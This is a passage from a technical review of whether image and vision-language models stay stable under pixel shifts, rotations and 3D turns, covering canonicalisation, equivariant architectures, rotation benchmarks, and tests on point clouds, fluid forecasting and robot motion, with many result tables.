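The closest match changed about three to six times as often as the label in the first three networks. A label depends only on which category gets the highest score, so the representation can change somewhat without affecting it. In the matching test, several of the 1,300 pictures may be almost equally similar, and a tiny change can then reverse their order. The widely quoted result that a one-pixel shift affects about 40 per cent of pictures in leading models comes from the matching test under the worst shift. A random shift changed DINOv2's label for 2.4 per cent of pictures.

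The alias-free network's output changed least of the three, although its design does not guarantee stability under these shifts. Its advantage in keeping the same label shrank as the shifts grew. The worst shift of up to 9 pixels changed its label for 12.3 per cent of pictures, compared with 15.8 per cent for DINOv2.

### Crop selection

Shifman and Weiss's own fix, used in the last row of the table, needs no retraining. It scores every possible crop of the picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. This is canonicalisation for translations. If the same crop scores highest before and after a shift, the network receives the same pixels and must give the same output.

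In their main test, the picture was 224 pixels wide and the smaller crop 140, which leaves 85 possible positions in each direction. The original picture and its eight one-pixel shifts contain 87 × 87 different crops between them, and 83 × 83 of these appear in all nine pictures. If every crop is equally likely to have the highest score, the same crop wins in all nine with a probability of

(83/87)² ≈ 0.91.

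The actual robustness is higher, because the network often gives the same output for two slightly different crops.

The score does not have to locate the object. One of the two scoring rules multiplies the crop's pixels by fixed random numbers, adds the products, divides the sum and keeps the remainder. The other favours crops whose centre contrasts with its surroundings.

The method loses accuracy because it uses a smaller part of the picture, and the loss varies between networks. DINOv2 lost about 1.5 points and OpenCLIP between 1.6 and 3.6, depending on the scoring rule. Two ConvNeXt networks, a modern convolutional design, lost 4.5 to 5.4. Smaller crops make the method more robust but less accurate. The guarantee weakens for larger shifts, falling to 42 per cent for shifts of up to 9 pixels, and it does not cover fractional shifts.

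The method can be exact for cyclic shifts if crops may wrap around the edges. A picture and its shifted copy then contain the same set of crops, so the method always selects the same one. With wrap-around crops, DINOv2's accuracy was 83.9 per cent, almost unchanged.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Several methods now give exact invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but none does so for the shifts a real camera produces. Recent tests still find that small shifts affect widely used models. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. They cyclically shifted each picture 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels left or right. At least one of these eight shifts changed the answer for 19 per cent of pictures with GPT-4o and 17 per cent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A single shift changed the answer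 in 8 per cent of cases with GPT-4o and 7 per cent with Gemini. For five smaller open models, at least one shift changed the answer for 11 to 24 per cent of pictures.

The questions came from a benchmark designed to be hard for such models, so these rates may be higher than in everyday use. In these tests, answers that stayed the same after small changes were also more likely to be correct. The version of GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so the results do not show how the newest models behave.

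Work from 2026 treats the patch grid as a remaining source of error in CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3. *PPOM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture that a CLIP-based classifier labelled wrongly at 13 of 16 horizontal positions of the grid. Averaging the classifier's scores over the original picture and eight copies shifted by half a patch raised average accuracy on 11 datasets by about half a percentage point.

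Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, averages over four positions of the patch grid for tasks such as labelling every pixel of a street scene. With DINOv3, this raised the score from 52.9 to 53.5 but increased the time per picture from 21 to 88 milliseconds. Averaging over four ordinary whole-pixel shifts gave about half that gain. With 16-pixel patches there are 256 grid positions, so averaging over four or nine reduces the dependence on position without removing it.

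## Do image models recognise rotated pictures and objects?

An image classifier trained only on upright pictures makes many more mistakes on pictures turned by 90 or 180 degrees. An ordinary convolution applies its filters in only one orientation, so a filter that responds to horizontal edges stops responding when a quarter-turn makes those edges vertical. Training on rotated pictures removes most of the extra mistakes, but usually not all.

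Luu, Luu and Thang (2026), in *GC-LIF*, measured the loss on five sets of small pictures: handwritten digits (MNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and colour photographs in 10 and 100 categories (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). They trained an ordinary convolutional network and a group-convolution network, which has about the same number of weights but applies each filter in four orientations. They tested both on every test picture in all four orientations and averaged the results. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

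| Pictures | Ordinary, upright only | Ordinary, four orientations | Ordinary trained on rotations, four orientations | Equivariant, four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 | 43.2 | 96.3 | 97.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.1 | 34.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
| KMNIST | 93.9 | 35.3 | 79.6 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.9 | 46.7 | 73.0 | 79.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.5 | 30.3 | 42.4 | 47.2 |

The ordinary network's average accuracy fell by 19 to 59 percentage points. These averages include upright pictures, so they understate how badly the network did on rotated ones. On rotated pictures alone, it was right about 16 per cent of the time for clothing and Japanese characters, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

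The equivariant network was trained only on upright pictures, but its accuracy over the four orientations was within 0.01 points of its upright accuracy. Adding rotated training pictures changed its accuracy by less than half a point. This is expected because a rotated copy of a training picture gives an exactly invariant network the same error and the same weight changes as the original. The equivariant network was clearly more accurate than the augmented network on three of the five datasets, but on MNIST and CIFAR-100 the difference was within the variation between the four training runs. It also needed about four times as many multiplications.

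Luu and colleagues mainly study spiking networks, whose units add up their inputs over time and send a pulse when the total passes a threshold. To be equivariant, such a network needs equivariant convolutions, and each unit's threshold and the rate at which its total leaks away must also be the same in all four orientations. When they let these constants vary by only 1 per cent between orientations, 6.8 per cent of the pulses in the third block of an untrained network no longer matched after a rotation. With shared constants, all of about two million pulses matched.

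### Four strengths of augmentation

In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of rotation in the training data. They used VMamba, a network that cuts a picture into patches and scans them along four paths, carrying a summary of the earlier patches along each path. Giving the picture a quarter-turn changes the order in which a path scans the patches. In the equivariant version, a quarter-turn exchanges the four paths exactly, and the paths share their weights.

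They trained both versions on 130,000 photographs in 100 categories, with random rotations of up to 0, 30, 120 or 180 degrees in either direction. The equivariance error is a normalised mean squared difference, which is zero if rotating the picture leaves the output unchanged. The other columns show accuracy in per cent.

| Training rotations | Equivariance error, ordinary | Ordinary, upright | Ordinary, 90° | Ordinary, 180° | Ordinary, 270° | Equivariant, each orientation |
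|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 88.0 | 76.4 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Up to 30° | 0.440 | 87.8 | 77.8 | 75.7 | 77.0 | 88.6 |
| Up to 120° | 0.158 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 79.1 | 83.3 | 88.4 |
| Up to 180° | 0.179 | 86.5 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 88.5 |

Training with rotations of up to 30 degrees hardly helped the ordinary network with quarter-turns. Rotations of up to 120 degrees include the quarter-turns but not the half-turn, and the network stayed weakest on upside-down pictures. Training with the full range of rotations brought all four accuracies to within 1.5 points of one another but lowered accuracy on upright pictures by 1.5 points. The equivariance error was still 0.179, slightly higher than with rotations of up to 120 degrees, so the network's output changed with orientation even though its accuracy barely did. The equivariant version's error was 0.0003 in every case, which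 Zhao and colleagues attribute to rounding. It had a third as many weights as the ordinary network and ran about 1.2 times slower.

Running an ordinary network on all four rotated copies of a picture and averaging the outputs also gives exact invariance to quarter-turns. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a narrower VMamba, so that the four runs together took as much computation as one run of the equivariant network. Its accuracy was 84.5 per cent, about 4 points lower than the equivariant network's.

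They also tested networks that label every pixel, whose output should turn with the picture. Scores measure the overlap between predicted and correct regions. On Cityscapes street scenes, the ordinary network's score fell from 78.4 to 32.7 after rotation, while the equivariant network stayed at 78.0. On aerial photographs of Potsdam, the ordinary network scored 53.2 both before and after. Street photographs have the sky at the top and the road at the bottom, but aerial photographs have no natural upright direction, so the training set already contains buildings and roads in many orientations. The equivariant network still did better on the Potsdam pictures, scoring 59.5, perhaps because everything it learned about a building in one orientation also applied in the other three.

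### Why 45 degrees is harder than 90

Rotation equivariance can be exact on a square grid of pixels only for quarter-turns. If the centre of rotation is on a pixel, that pixel has exactly four neighbours at a distance of one pixel, to the right, above, to the left and below. A rotation that moves every pixel exactly onto a pixel must move the right-hand neighbour to one of these four positions, so its angle must be a multiple of 90 degrees. If the centre is at the corner between four pixels, the same argument applies to those four.

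For other angles, a computer has to estimate brightnesses between pixels. Suppose the pixel immediately right of the centre has brightness 1 and all the others have 0. Turning the picture 45 degrees anticlockwise moves the centre of the bright pixel to a point between pixels. Bilinear interpolation, a common method that takes a weighted average of the four nearest pixels, gives 0.59 to the pixel diagonally up and to the right of the picture's centre, and 0.21 each to the pixels directly right and directly above. If a layer then subtracts 0.6 from each value and applies ReLU, the original picture gives 0.4 at one place, but the turned picture gives zero everywhere.

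The filters have the same problem, because they are small grids too. Luu and colleagues built networks that apply each filter in eight orientations, 45 degrees apart. One way to turn a filter is to interpolate its weights, but they also tried defining it as a smooth function, turning that function exactly, and reading off its values at the pixels. This reduced the relative equivariance error of two untrained layers from 0.242 to 0.160.

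The remaining error matters a lot without augmentation. On the Japanese characters, the network with ordinary activations and eight orientations averaged 56.1 per cent accuracy over all eight test orientations after training on upright pictures. Training on all eight orientations raised this to 92.1 per cent. Augmentation added almost nothing when equivariance was exact. Luu and colleagues suggest a polar grid, which arranges pixels in rings, as one way to make finer rotations exact.

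### How downsampling breaks the symmetry

Even for quarter-turns, a network can lose exact equivariance if its downsampling doesn't fit the width of its input. Suppose a max-pooling layer keeps the larger value of each pair of pixels, starting from the left, and its input is a row of five pixels, (9, 0, 0, 0, 0). The fifth pixel has no partner, so the layer drops it and outputs (9, 0). A half-turn reverses the row to (0, 0, 0, 0, 9), and the layer now drops the bright pixel and outputs (0, 0). With six pixels, every pixel has a partner, so reversing the row reverses the output.

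*Using and Abusing Equivariance* derives the general condition, which every layer has to meet. If a layer's input is i pixels wide and its window is k pixels wide and moves s pixels at a time, i − k must be divisible by s. With a window of 3 and a step of 2, an input width of 33 works, but 32 does not.

To show that a network can learn to use the mismatch, the researchers trained a small group-convolution network to tell a picture from a copy rotated by 90 degrees. Its last steps pooled over all positions and all four orientations, which should have made the task impossible. The network told the two apart perfectly when the picture was 32 pixels wide, but could not when it was 33 pixels wide.

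Networks also learn to use this mismatch when their task doesn't require telling rotations apart. The researchers trained a group-convolution network on ImageNet at the usual width of 224 pixels. After training, the equivariance error in its last stage was higher than with random starting weights. The last-stage error also rose when they trained a similar network on PatchCamelyon, a dataset of microscope images of tissue, where orientation should carry no information. They could not explain what the network gained from the higher error.

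They then compared exact and inexact versions of the same networks, which differed only in input width. The table gives their accuracies in per cent after training without added rotations.

| Network | CIFAR-10, upright | CIFAR-10, four orientations | ImageNet, upright | ImageNet, four orientations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.2 | 52.7 | 70.0 | 48.1 |
| Group convolution, inexact | 94.8 | 79.2 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
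| Group convolution, exact | 93.4 | 93.4 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

On CIFAR-10, making the network's symmetry inexact raised its score on upright pictures by 1.4 points but lowered its average over the four orientations by 14 points. On ImageNet, it brought no gain on upright pictures and lowered the average by more than 12 points. The group-convolution networks were at least slightly better than the ordinary one even on upright pictures, where equivariance isn't needed. The researchers suggest that the extra computation in group convolution may explain some of this advantage.

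The exact network also did better at angles between the quarter-turns. In one experiment, it was trained on digits rotated by about 45 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, and became almost invariant at every angle. Quarter-turned copies of that range cover most of the circle, so the network needed to learn only about a quarter of the circle from data.

### Recognising, naming and imagining a rotation

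A vision-language model that can answer one kind of question about a rotated picture may fail at another. For example, it may recognise the dog in an upside-down photograph but be unable to say how far the photograph has been rotated, or to work out from the upright photograph alone what the rotated one would show.

An invariant network can recognise a rotated object but cannot identify the angle of rotation, because its output is the same for all four orientations of a picture. A model that fails to name a rotation may therefore still recognise rotated objects perfectly.

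In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of pictures and compared how well they recognised the objects and the rotations. The pictures were photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. The second picture in each pair was a turned copy of either the first picture or a different one, rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. When asked to name the object, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right for every pair of photographs and for about 95 and 98 per cent of the sketch pairs, respectively. This test was easy because the first picture was upright, so a model could name the object without using the turned one.

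The researchers also asked the models whether rotating the first picture could produce the second, a yes-or-no question that guessing would get right half the time. GPT-5.2 was 99.5 per cent accurate on photographs and 92.3 per cent on sketches, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.7 and 86.5 per cent. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, named the object in every pair of photographs but scored only 50.3 per cent on the rotation question because it almost always answered no.

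Accuracy was lower again for handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare, turned by 10 to 90 degrees. GPT-5.2 scored 75.6 per cent and Gemini 76.9. Showing the character at a smaller size in the second picture, instead of rotating it, also reduced accuracy. The two models then scored 79.7 and 82.6 per cent, compared with 98.8 and 96.7 when neither size nor orientation changed.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models depend on recognising familiar things and have little grasp of geometry. The difference between photographs and sketches supports this, because the angles were the same for both. The results for characters fit the conclusion less well. GPT-5.2 accepted 70 per cent of the truly rotated characters from the 50 scripts, but only 53 per cent of rotated letters in Times New Roman, which it must have seen far more often. Some errors may also come from how the models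 interpreted the question. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the share of rotated Malayalam characters that GPT-5.2 accepted from 34 to 85 per cent, while its accuracy on non-matching pairs fell only from 94 to 91 per cent.

In *RotBench*, Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025) asked models to name the angle by which a picture had been rotated. They collected 350 pictures, discarded any whose orientation people could not reliably tell, and showed each one at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees anticlockwise. The model chose among these four angles, so guessing would be right a quarter of the time. The table shows percentage accuracy on the 50 pictures on which they also tested people.

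| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 41 | 81 | 59 |
| o3 | 100 | 45 | 70 | 48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 50 | 72 | 40 |

The models recognised upright pictures, and usually upside-down ones, but did poorly with pictures on their sides. If a model always detected that a picture was on its side and then guessed the direction, its accuracies at 90 and 270 degrees would add up to 100 per cent, however biased its guesses were. The sums here are 100, 93 and 90. GPT-4o, an older model, also confused the two directions. On the 300 other pictures, over three runs, it answered 270 degrees for 459 of the 900 pictures at 90 degrees, and 90 degrees for 424 of the 900 at 270. But guessing the direction can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 did better when the only choice was between clockwise and anticlockwise.

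Niu and colleagues worked around the problem by using the models' strength with upright and upside-down pictures. They rotated each picture by a further 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, asked GPT-4o for the angle each time, subtracted the rotation they had added, and took the majority answer. Two of the four copies are always upright or upside down, so GPT-4o usually gets those two right. Accuracy rose from 65 to 88 per cent at 90 degrees and from 21 to 86 at 270, but fell from 87 to 86 on upright pictures and from 85 to 80 on upside-down ones. Retraining a small open model on 1,000 other photographs worked less well. It learned to recognise upside-down pictures, but whenever it improved at 90 degrees it got worse at 270, and vice versa. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

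In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that imagining a rotation was harder still for the models they tested. They showed each model a short printed string and asked how it would read after a half-turn. For example, 68 becomes 89, because the order reverses and the 6 turns into a 9. MiniCPM-V-4.5, the best of nine small open models, read 95 per cent of the original strings and 96 per cent of the rotated ones, but predicted the rotated string from the original only 6 per cent of the time. The rotated strings look like ordinary text, so the models didn't need to recognise upside-down letters to read them.

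The models also did poorly on the task when Wang and colleagues typed the string into the prompt instead of showing a picture, so poor vision cannot fully explain the failure. One model's internal state during prediction came close to its state when reading the rotated picture, but its final layers still favoured the original string. The researchers did not test any large commercial models.

### Objects turned in depth

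The result of rotating a picture in its plane depends only on the picture and the rotation, but when an object turns in depth, the new picture also depends on the object's shape. Suppose one photograph shows a mug with its handle hidden behind it, and another shows a cup of the same shape with no handle. The two photographs can be identical, but if both objects turn halfway round, a handle comes into view on only one of them. An operation on images must give a single result for each picture, so no such operation can represent a turn in depth. For a picture x and a turn in depth g, gx is therefore undefined, and the condition f(gx) = f(x) has no meaning.

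One photograph does not determine how a scene would look after even a small sideways movement of the camera, because near things shift more than distant ones and the photograph does not show how far away they are. A flat print of the scene could look exactly like the real scene from the first camera position but different from the second.

Designers can build the handling of 3D rotations into a network if its input records positions in 3D. A single photograph doesn't show the hidden parts of an object, so the network has to estimate them from what it has learned about similar objects, and the estimate may be wrong.

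In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and networks on 3D models of 51 objects, rendered upright and in random orientations against an empty background. People and networks chose between two names for each object. With upright objects, four of the five image-only networks made no mistakes and the fifth made one. With rotated objects, the best of these networks, SWAG, was right 70.1 per cent of the time, while people with unlimited time were right 98.9 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

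Part of this gap comes from the choice of pictures. The researchers used another network, EfficientNet, to pick the poses, and almost half of the rotated pictures were ones it had got wrong. On the other rotated pictures, SWAG scored 82 per cent and people almost 100.

Versions of GPT-4 and Claude also lost accuracy on the rotated objects, but Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent, close to the human result. A model can therefore learn to recognise objects in unusual poses, although no design can guarantee that it will.

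People needed time to recognise rotated objects. When a picture appeared for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, accuracy on rotated objects fell towards the level of the image-only networks. Accuracy on upright objects fell much less, so poor visibility alone does not explain the drop. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people use extra mental steps to recognise an object in an unusual pose. Even under time pressure, though, people and networks made mistakes on different pictures.

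Recognising a place from a new viewpoint is harder than naming an object, because it depends on how the parts are arranged as well as what they are. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts the Four Mountains Test, which clinicians use to detect problems with spatial memory. The test gives the model a computer-generated landscape with four peaks, then four candidate pictures, all rendered from the same direction. One candidate shows the original landscape with new colours and lighting. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

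When the viewpoint stayed the same, GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly in all 20 trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65 per cent of them. When the viewpoint changed by 45 to 180 degrees, GPT-5.6 Luna chose correctly in 31 per cent of 80 trials and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 39 per cent. With so few trials, 31 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The one human participant scored 100 per cent when the viewpoint stayed the same and 82 per cent when it changed, which shows that the task is possible but not how well people usually do.

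GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash did better when the wrong candidates were less similar to the original. Frey measured similarity by rotating one layout to fit the other as well as possible, then averaging the remaining distances between matching peaks. In the main test, this average was typically 6.8 metres for the most similar wrong candidate. Increasing it to 31.4 metres, with the same landscapes and viewpoints, raised accuracy to 55 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna and 85 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of the open models that Frey retested improved significantly.

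Frey concludes that the two commercial models have a coarse map of the landscape. Their improvement with more distant alternatives supports this, because a model with no information about the layout would not have improved. Their mistakes in the main test give little evidence of a map, because they picked the most similar of the three wrong alternatives no more often than the others, whereas the human participant picked it in 10 of 14 mistakes. A coarse map could also explain this if all three alternatives were too close to the original for the models to tell them apart.

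At 135 degrees, average accuracy over all 16 models was 15 per cent, significantly worse than guessing, and it rose again to 23 per cent at 180 degrees. Frey suggests that the models compare pictures by a shortcut, such as matching a mirror image of the original, which works for some half-turns but leads them to choose the wrong landscape at intermediate angles.

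## What do tests on 3D shapes, flows and robot motion show?

A computer model of a 3D shape stores the position of every point, so researchers can shift or rotate it exactly and test whether a network still works on it. They can run the same test on simulated fluids and recorded robot motion. Ordinary networks do badly on most of these tests, but they do better when their training data contain many orientations.

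### 3D shapes

The usual test uses the 12,311 object models in ModelNet40, all stored upright. Researchers rotate each shape at random, either about the vertical axis only, written z, or in any direction, written SO(3). In the z/SO(3) setting, they train networks on z rotations and test them on SO(3) rotations. For comparison, they run z/z and SO(3)/SO(3), where training and testing use the same kind of rotation. Papers that still use these three settings include *Hierarchical Direction Perception via Atomic Dot-Product Operators for Rotation-Invariant Point Clouds Learning* (2025) and *Equivariant Sheaf Neural Networks* (2026).

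Rotating a chair about the vertical axis keeps it upright, but a random 3D rotation usually tips it over. Fewer than one in a hundred random rotations leave it within 10 degrees of upright, so training on rotations about the vertical axis covers very few of the orientations in the z/SO(3) test.

The table gives early results from the 2021 paper that introduced Vector Neurons. Congyue Deng and colleagues compared two ordinary networks, PointNet and DGCNN, with versions rebuilt using Vector Neurons. PointNet processes each point separately before combining the results, while DGCNN also compares each point with its neighbours. Accuracies are in per cent.

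| Network | z/z | z/SO(3) | SO(3)/SO(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 85.9 | 19.6 | 74.7 |
| PointNet with Vector Neurons | 77.5 | 77.5 | 77.2 |
| DGCNN | 90.3 | 33.8 | 88.6 |
| DGCNN with Vector Neurons | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

Making the networks equivariant lowered accuracy on upright shapes by 8.4 points for PointNet but only 0.8 for DGCNN. Training ordinary DGCNN on shapes in all orientations brought its accuracy on rotated shapes back to 88.6 per cent, slightly below the equivariant version. Accuracy on upright shapes did not reliably predict accuracy on tilted ones. PCNN, another ordinary network, was trained on upright shapes and scored 92.3 per cent when tested on upright shapes (z/z) but 11.9 per cent when tested on shapes in any orientation (z/SO(3)).

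Deng and colleagues also tested shape reconstruction, where the output has to turn with the input. Each network received 300 noisy points from an object's surface and had to reconstruct the whole shape, and was scored on the overlap between the reconstructed and true volumes. After training on unrotated shapes, the ordinary network's score fell from 71.4 per cent to 30.9 per cent when the test shapes were rotated, while the equivariant network scored 69.3 per cent on the rotated shapes. Making only the second half of the network invariant did not help, with a score of 31.0 per cent. Training the ordinary network on rotated shapes raised its score to 58.2 per cent, but some of its reconstructions were blurry averages of several poses, and it reconstructed one car as a chair.

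The result of such a test also depends on the choice of rotations. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), a benchmark that includes scans of real rooms and products, excludes one kind of rotation from its statistics, in which each shape is turned by the same angle about all three axes in succession. A half-turn about each of the three axes returns a shape to its starting orientation, so a larger angle did not always make the test harder.

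### Digits and weather on a sphere

*Spherical CNNs* (2018) introduced an early test for data on a sphere, such as images from a 360-degree camera. The researchers trained two small networks on handwritten digits projected onto the northern half of a sphere. One was an ordinary convolutional network that worked on a flat grid of the sphere, and the other used convolutions designed for rotations of the sphere. On unrotated digits, the ordinary network was 98 per cent accurate and the spherical one 96 per cent. On randomly rotated digits, the ordinary network fell to 11 per cent, about the level of guessing, and the spherical one scored 94 per cent.

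The failure comes from flattening the sphere into a map. If the map's rows and columns are latitude and longitude, turning the sphere about the axis through its poles shifts the picture sideways, which a convolution can handle. Any other rotation stretches some parts of the picture and squeezes others.

Training on rotated digits raised the ordinary network's accuracy on rotated digits only to 23 per cent. This result is weak evidence about how well augmentation works in general, because the network had just two convolutional layers, and PointNet reached 74.7 per cent after similar training.

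*SO(3)-Equivariant Neural Networks for Learning from Scalar and Vector Fields on Spheres* (2025) extends the comparison to global weather data. The researchers trained an ordinary and an equivariant network to predict vector fields, without augmentation, then rotated an input by 45 degrees about a horizontal axis. The equivariant network's equivariance error was negligible, while the ordinary network's prediction changed a great deal. Equivariance error does not measure accuracy, however. Real weather depends on the Earth's axis of rotation, so a network that is equivariant under every rotation may need that axis as an input, just as the forecaster for the thrown ball needed the direction of gravity.

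### Convection and ocean currents

Wang, Walters and Yu tested networks that forecast velocities up to ten steps ahead in simulated convection, the churning of a fluid heated from below. When they rotated the test data by multiples of 90 degrees, an ordinary network called a U-net had an error of 2.78, compared with 0.86 for a U-net trained with augmentation and 0.74 for an equivariant one. On the unrotated data, all the networks had similar errors. Rotation still raised the equivariant U-net's error slightly, from 0.68 to 0.74, because the network was only approximately equivariant.

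Rotating the data makes warm fluid move sideways instead of up, so the forecast has to use a new direction for buoyancy. The networks had no separate input for this direction, but it may be possible to infer it from the fluid's velocities and temperatures.

Wang, Walters and Yu also imitated an observer moving at constant speed by adding the same velocity at every point. On this data, an ordinary network called a ResNet had an error of 2.94. Augmentation reduced the error to 1.10. An equivariant version of the network, which subtracts the local average before each step and adds it back afterwards, reduced it to 0.71. A real moving observer would also see the whole pattern drift across the grid, which this test left out.

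In their ocean experiments, they trained networks on currents in parts of the Atlantic, Indian and North Pacific oceans and tested them on unrotated data from later dates and from a region of the South Pacific. All the equivariant networks had lower forecast errors than the ordinary ones. Rotation equivariance also made the predicted distribution of energy between large and small eddies more accurate. On later dates, it reduced the U-net's error on this measure from 0.77 to 0.42, whereas rotation augmentation gave an error of 0.79. These results suggest that equivariance can help on new data from the same frame, but they do not test a change of frame.

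### Turbulence as a source of rotated examples

An eddy of a given shape can appear in many orientations within one turbulent flow. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, tested whether an ordinary network can learn equivariance from this variety. They used a simulated flow between two walls. Each network took velocities on a coarse grid and predicted them on a grid four times finer in each direction. They measured equivariance error over the 24 rotations of a cube, which move grid points exactly onto other grid points.

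With more training data, the ordinary networks became more equivariant even without augmentation. McConkey and colleagues call this implicit data augmentation. The networks improved faster with data from the middle of the channel than with data from near a wall, where the flow has stronger preferred directions.

The table shows equivariance errors, in thousandths, after training on 1,500 samples.

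| Training data | Network | Tested mid-channel | Tested near the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-channel | Ordinary | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Mid-channel | Ordinary, augmented | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Mid-channel | Equivariant | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| Near the wall | Ordinary | 8.5 | 17 |
| Near the wall | Ordinary, augmented | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Near the wall | Equivariant | 0.038 | 0.051 |

When each network was tested only on the region it was trained on, the near-wall network's equivariance error was five times the other network's. Part of this difference comes from the test data, because both networks had larger errors near the wall. On the same test data, training near the wall still more than doubled the error. Explicit augmentation also helped the near-wall network more, because its training data contained fewer orientations.

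McConkey and colleagues found that networks with lower equivariance error tended to be more accurate on new flows, and argue that the equivariant network's advantage grows as the flow becomes less familiar. Their rounded figures only weakly support this. They tested the networks on a flow with a Reynolds number, a measure of how turbulent a flow is, about five times higher. After mid-channel training, the average errors were 0.0067 for the ordinary network, 0.0066 with augmentation and 0.0065 for the equivariant one. After near-wall training, all three were 0.013, although the equivariance errors of the ordinary and equivariant networks differed by a factor of more than 300.

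### Training on a 90-degree wedge

Hongbo Wang tested models that a robot could use to plan its actions. In these models, an encoder turns each observation into an internal code, and a predictor forecasts the next code from the current code and an action. Wang compared equivariant models, built from Vector Neurons and similar layers, with ordinary models that had 4.5 to 7.4 times as many parameters. Wang trained both kinds on orientations between 0 and 90 degrees, then tested them on the other orientations by rotating the observations and actions together.

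Wang divides each model's mean squared error by that of persistence, which forecasts no change, so a model with an error of 1 does no better than persistence. The 2D test simulates a robot pushing a block across a table, and the 3D tests use simulated point clouds. The ordinary model's errors come from one run, and its error ratios are medians over five runs, with the range in brackets.

| Test | Equivariant, every orientation | Ordinary, training wedge | Ordinary, worst unseen case | Ordinary, error ratio |
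|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D | 0.26 | 1.14 | 15.70 | 12.7 (9.8–15.2) |
| 3D, rotated | 0.23 | 0.31 | 5.28 | 17.2 (8.1–23.2) |
| 3D, rotated and shifted | 0.23 | 0.12 | 18.85 | 24.8 (19–157) |

The equivariant models had an error ratio of 1.00 in every run. In the 2D test, the ordinary model was already slightly worse than persistence inside the training wedge, so this row does not show a good model failing. A simpler version of the same task, in which the models worked with positions and directions instead of an internal code, gives better evidence. The ordinary model's error rose from 0.017 to 0.269 in that version. In the last row, the ordinary model received raw coordinates, while the equivariant one first subtracted the average position. Doing the same for the ordinary model would have removed the effect of the shifts.

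The ordinary model failed more at some predictions than at others. In one 2D test, its error for the pusher's position rose only from 0.002 to 0.089, because this motion is nearly linear and the model continued it correctly. Its error for the block's direction rose from 0.77 to 2.33.

The flat-error identity guarantees the equivariant model a ratio of 1.00, so measuring that ratio only checks that the code is correct. The ordinary model's failure is the empirical finding, because no theorem required it. The model could have learned a rule that also worked outside the wedge, as it nearly did for the pusher's position.

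The identity also means that the equivariant model makes the same errors in every orientation. In a 3D experiment with 512 training examples, its error was 0.43 in all orientations, which means its predictions were typically off by about two-thirds of the change it had to predict. The ordinary model's error was lower inside the wedge, at 0.22, but rose to 3.15 on random rotations.

Restricting a network's layers to make it equivariant can contribute to its errors. When Wang made two simulated objects twist each other, the ordinary model's error in the training orientations was 0.07 and the equivariant model's was 0.30. The twist depends on a cross product, which Vector Neurons cannot compute. Adding cross products to the equivariant model reduced the gap between the two errors by about a quarter.

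Wang also used 1,240 recorded movements of a real robot arm from the DROID dataset. The models predicted the position and orientation of the arm's gripper, which usually pointed down. On the original recordings, the errors were 0.003 for the equivariant model and 0.004 for the ordinary one. Rotating the recordings about the vertical axis multiplied the ordinary model's error by 7.4, and arbitrary rotations multiplied it by 11.4. The equivariant model's error was unchanged in both cases (a ratio of 1.000).

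Even after arbitrary rotations, the ordinary model's error was only about 0.05, still far better than persistence. Wang rotated the recordings on a computer and did not run the robot in new orientations. The test shows how the models handle new coordinates, but not how a real arm mounted on its side would behave.

### The augmentation control

Wang tested whether an ordinary model could do as well as an equivariant one if it trained on rotated examples. The models forecast simulated motion directly, without an internal code. Training on all rotations reduced the ordinary model's error ratio from 67 to 1.06 in 2D and from 951 to 1.46 in 3D. With enough rotated examples, its average error across orientations fell below the equivariant model's. But the ordinary model's equivariance error levelled off at 5 to 8 per cent of the output's size, while the equivariant model's was about 0.00001 per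 cent.

Covering only some of the rotations was much less effective. Wang trained the ordinary model on rotations covering half the circle, then gave it 16 times as much data and increased its size to about 300 times that of the equivariant model. The error ratio rose from 29.8 to 48.9 because the error fell faster in the covered half than in the other half.

Canonicalisation did as well as the equivariant model on typical inputs, with a ratio of 1.00. Averaging an ordinary model over the 60 rotations of an icosahedron gave a ratio of 1.16.

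These simulations favoured the equivariant model because Wang built the laws of motion from rotation-equivariant operations. To test a less favourable case, Wang added an effect along one fixed axis and did not give the models that axis as an input. As the effect grew stronger, the equivariant model's error over all orientations rose from 0.44 to 0.84 because it could not represent the effect. The ordinary model's error fell from 2.25 to 0.94, leaving the equivariant model only slightly ahead.

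### Why the planner must be equivariant too

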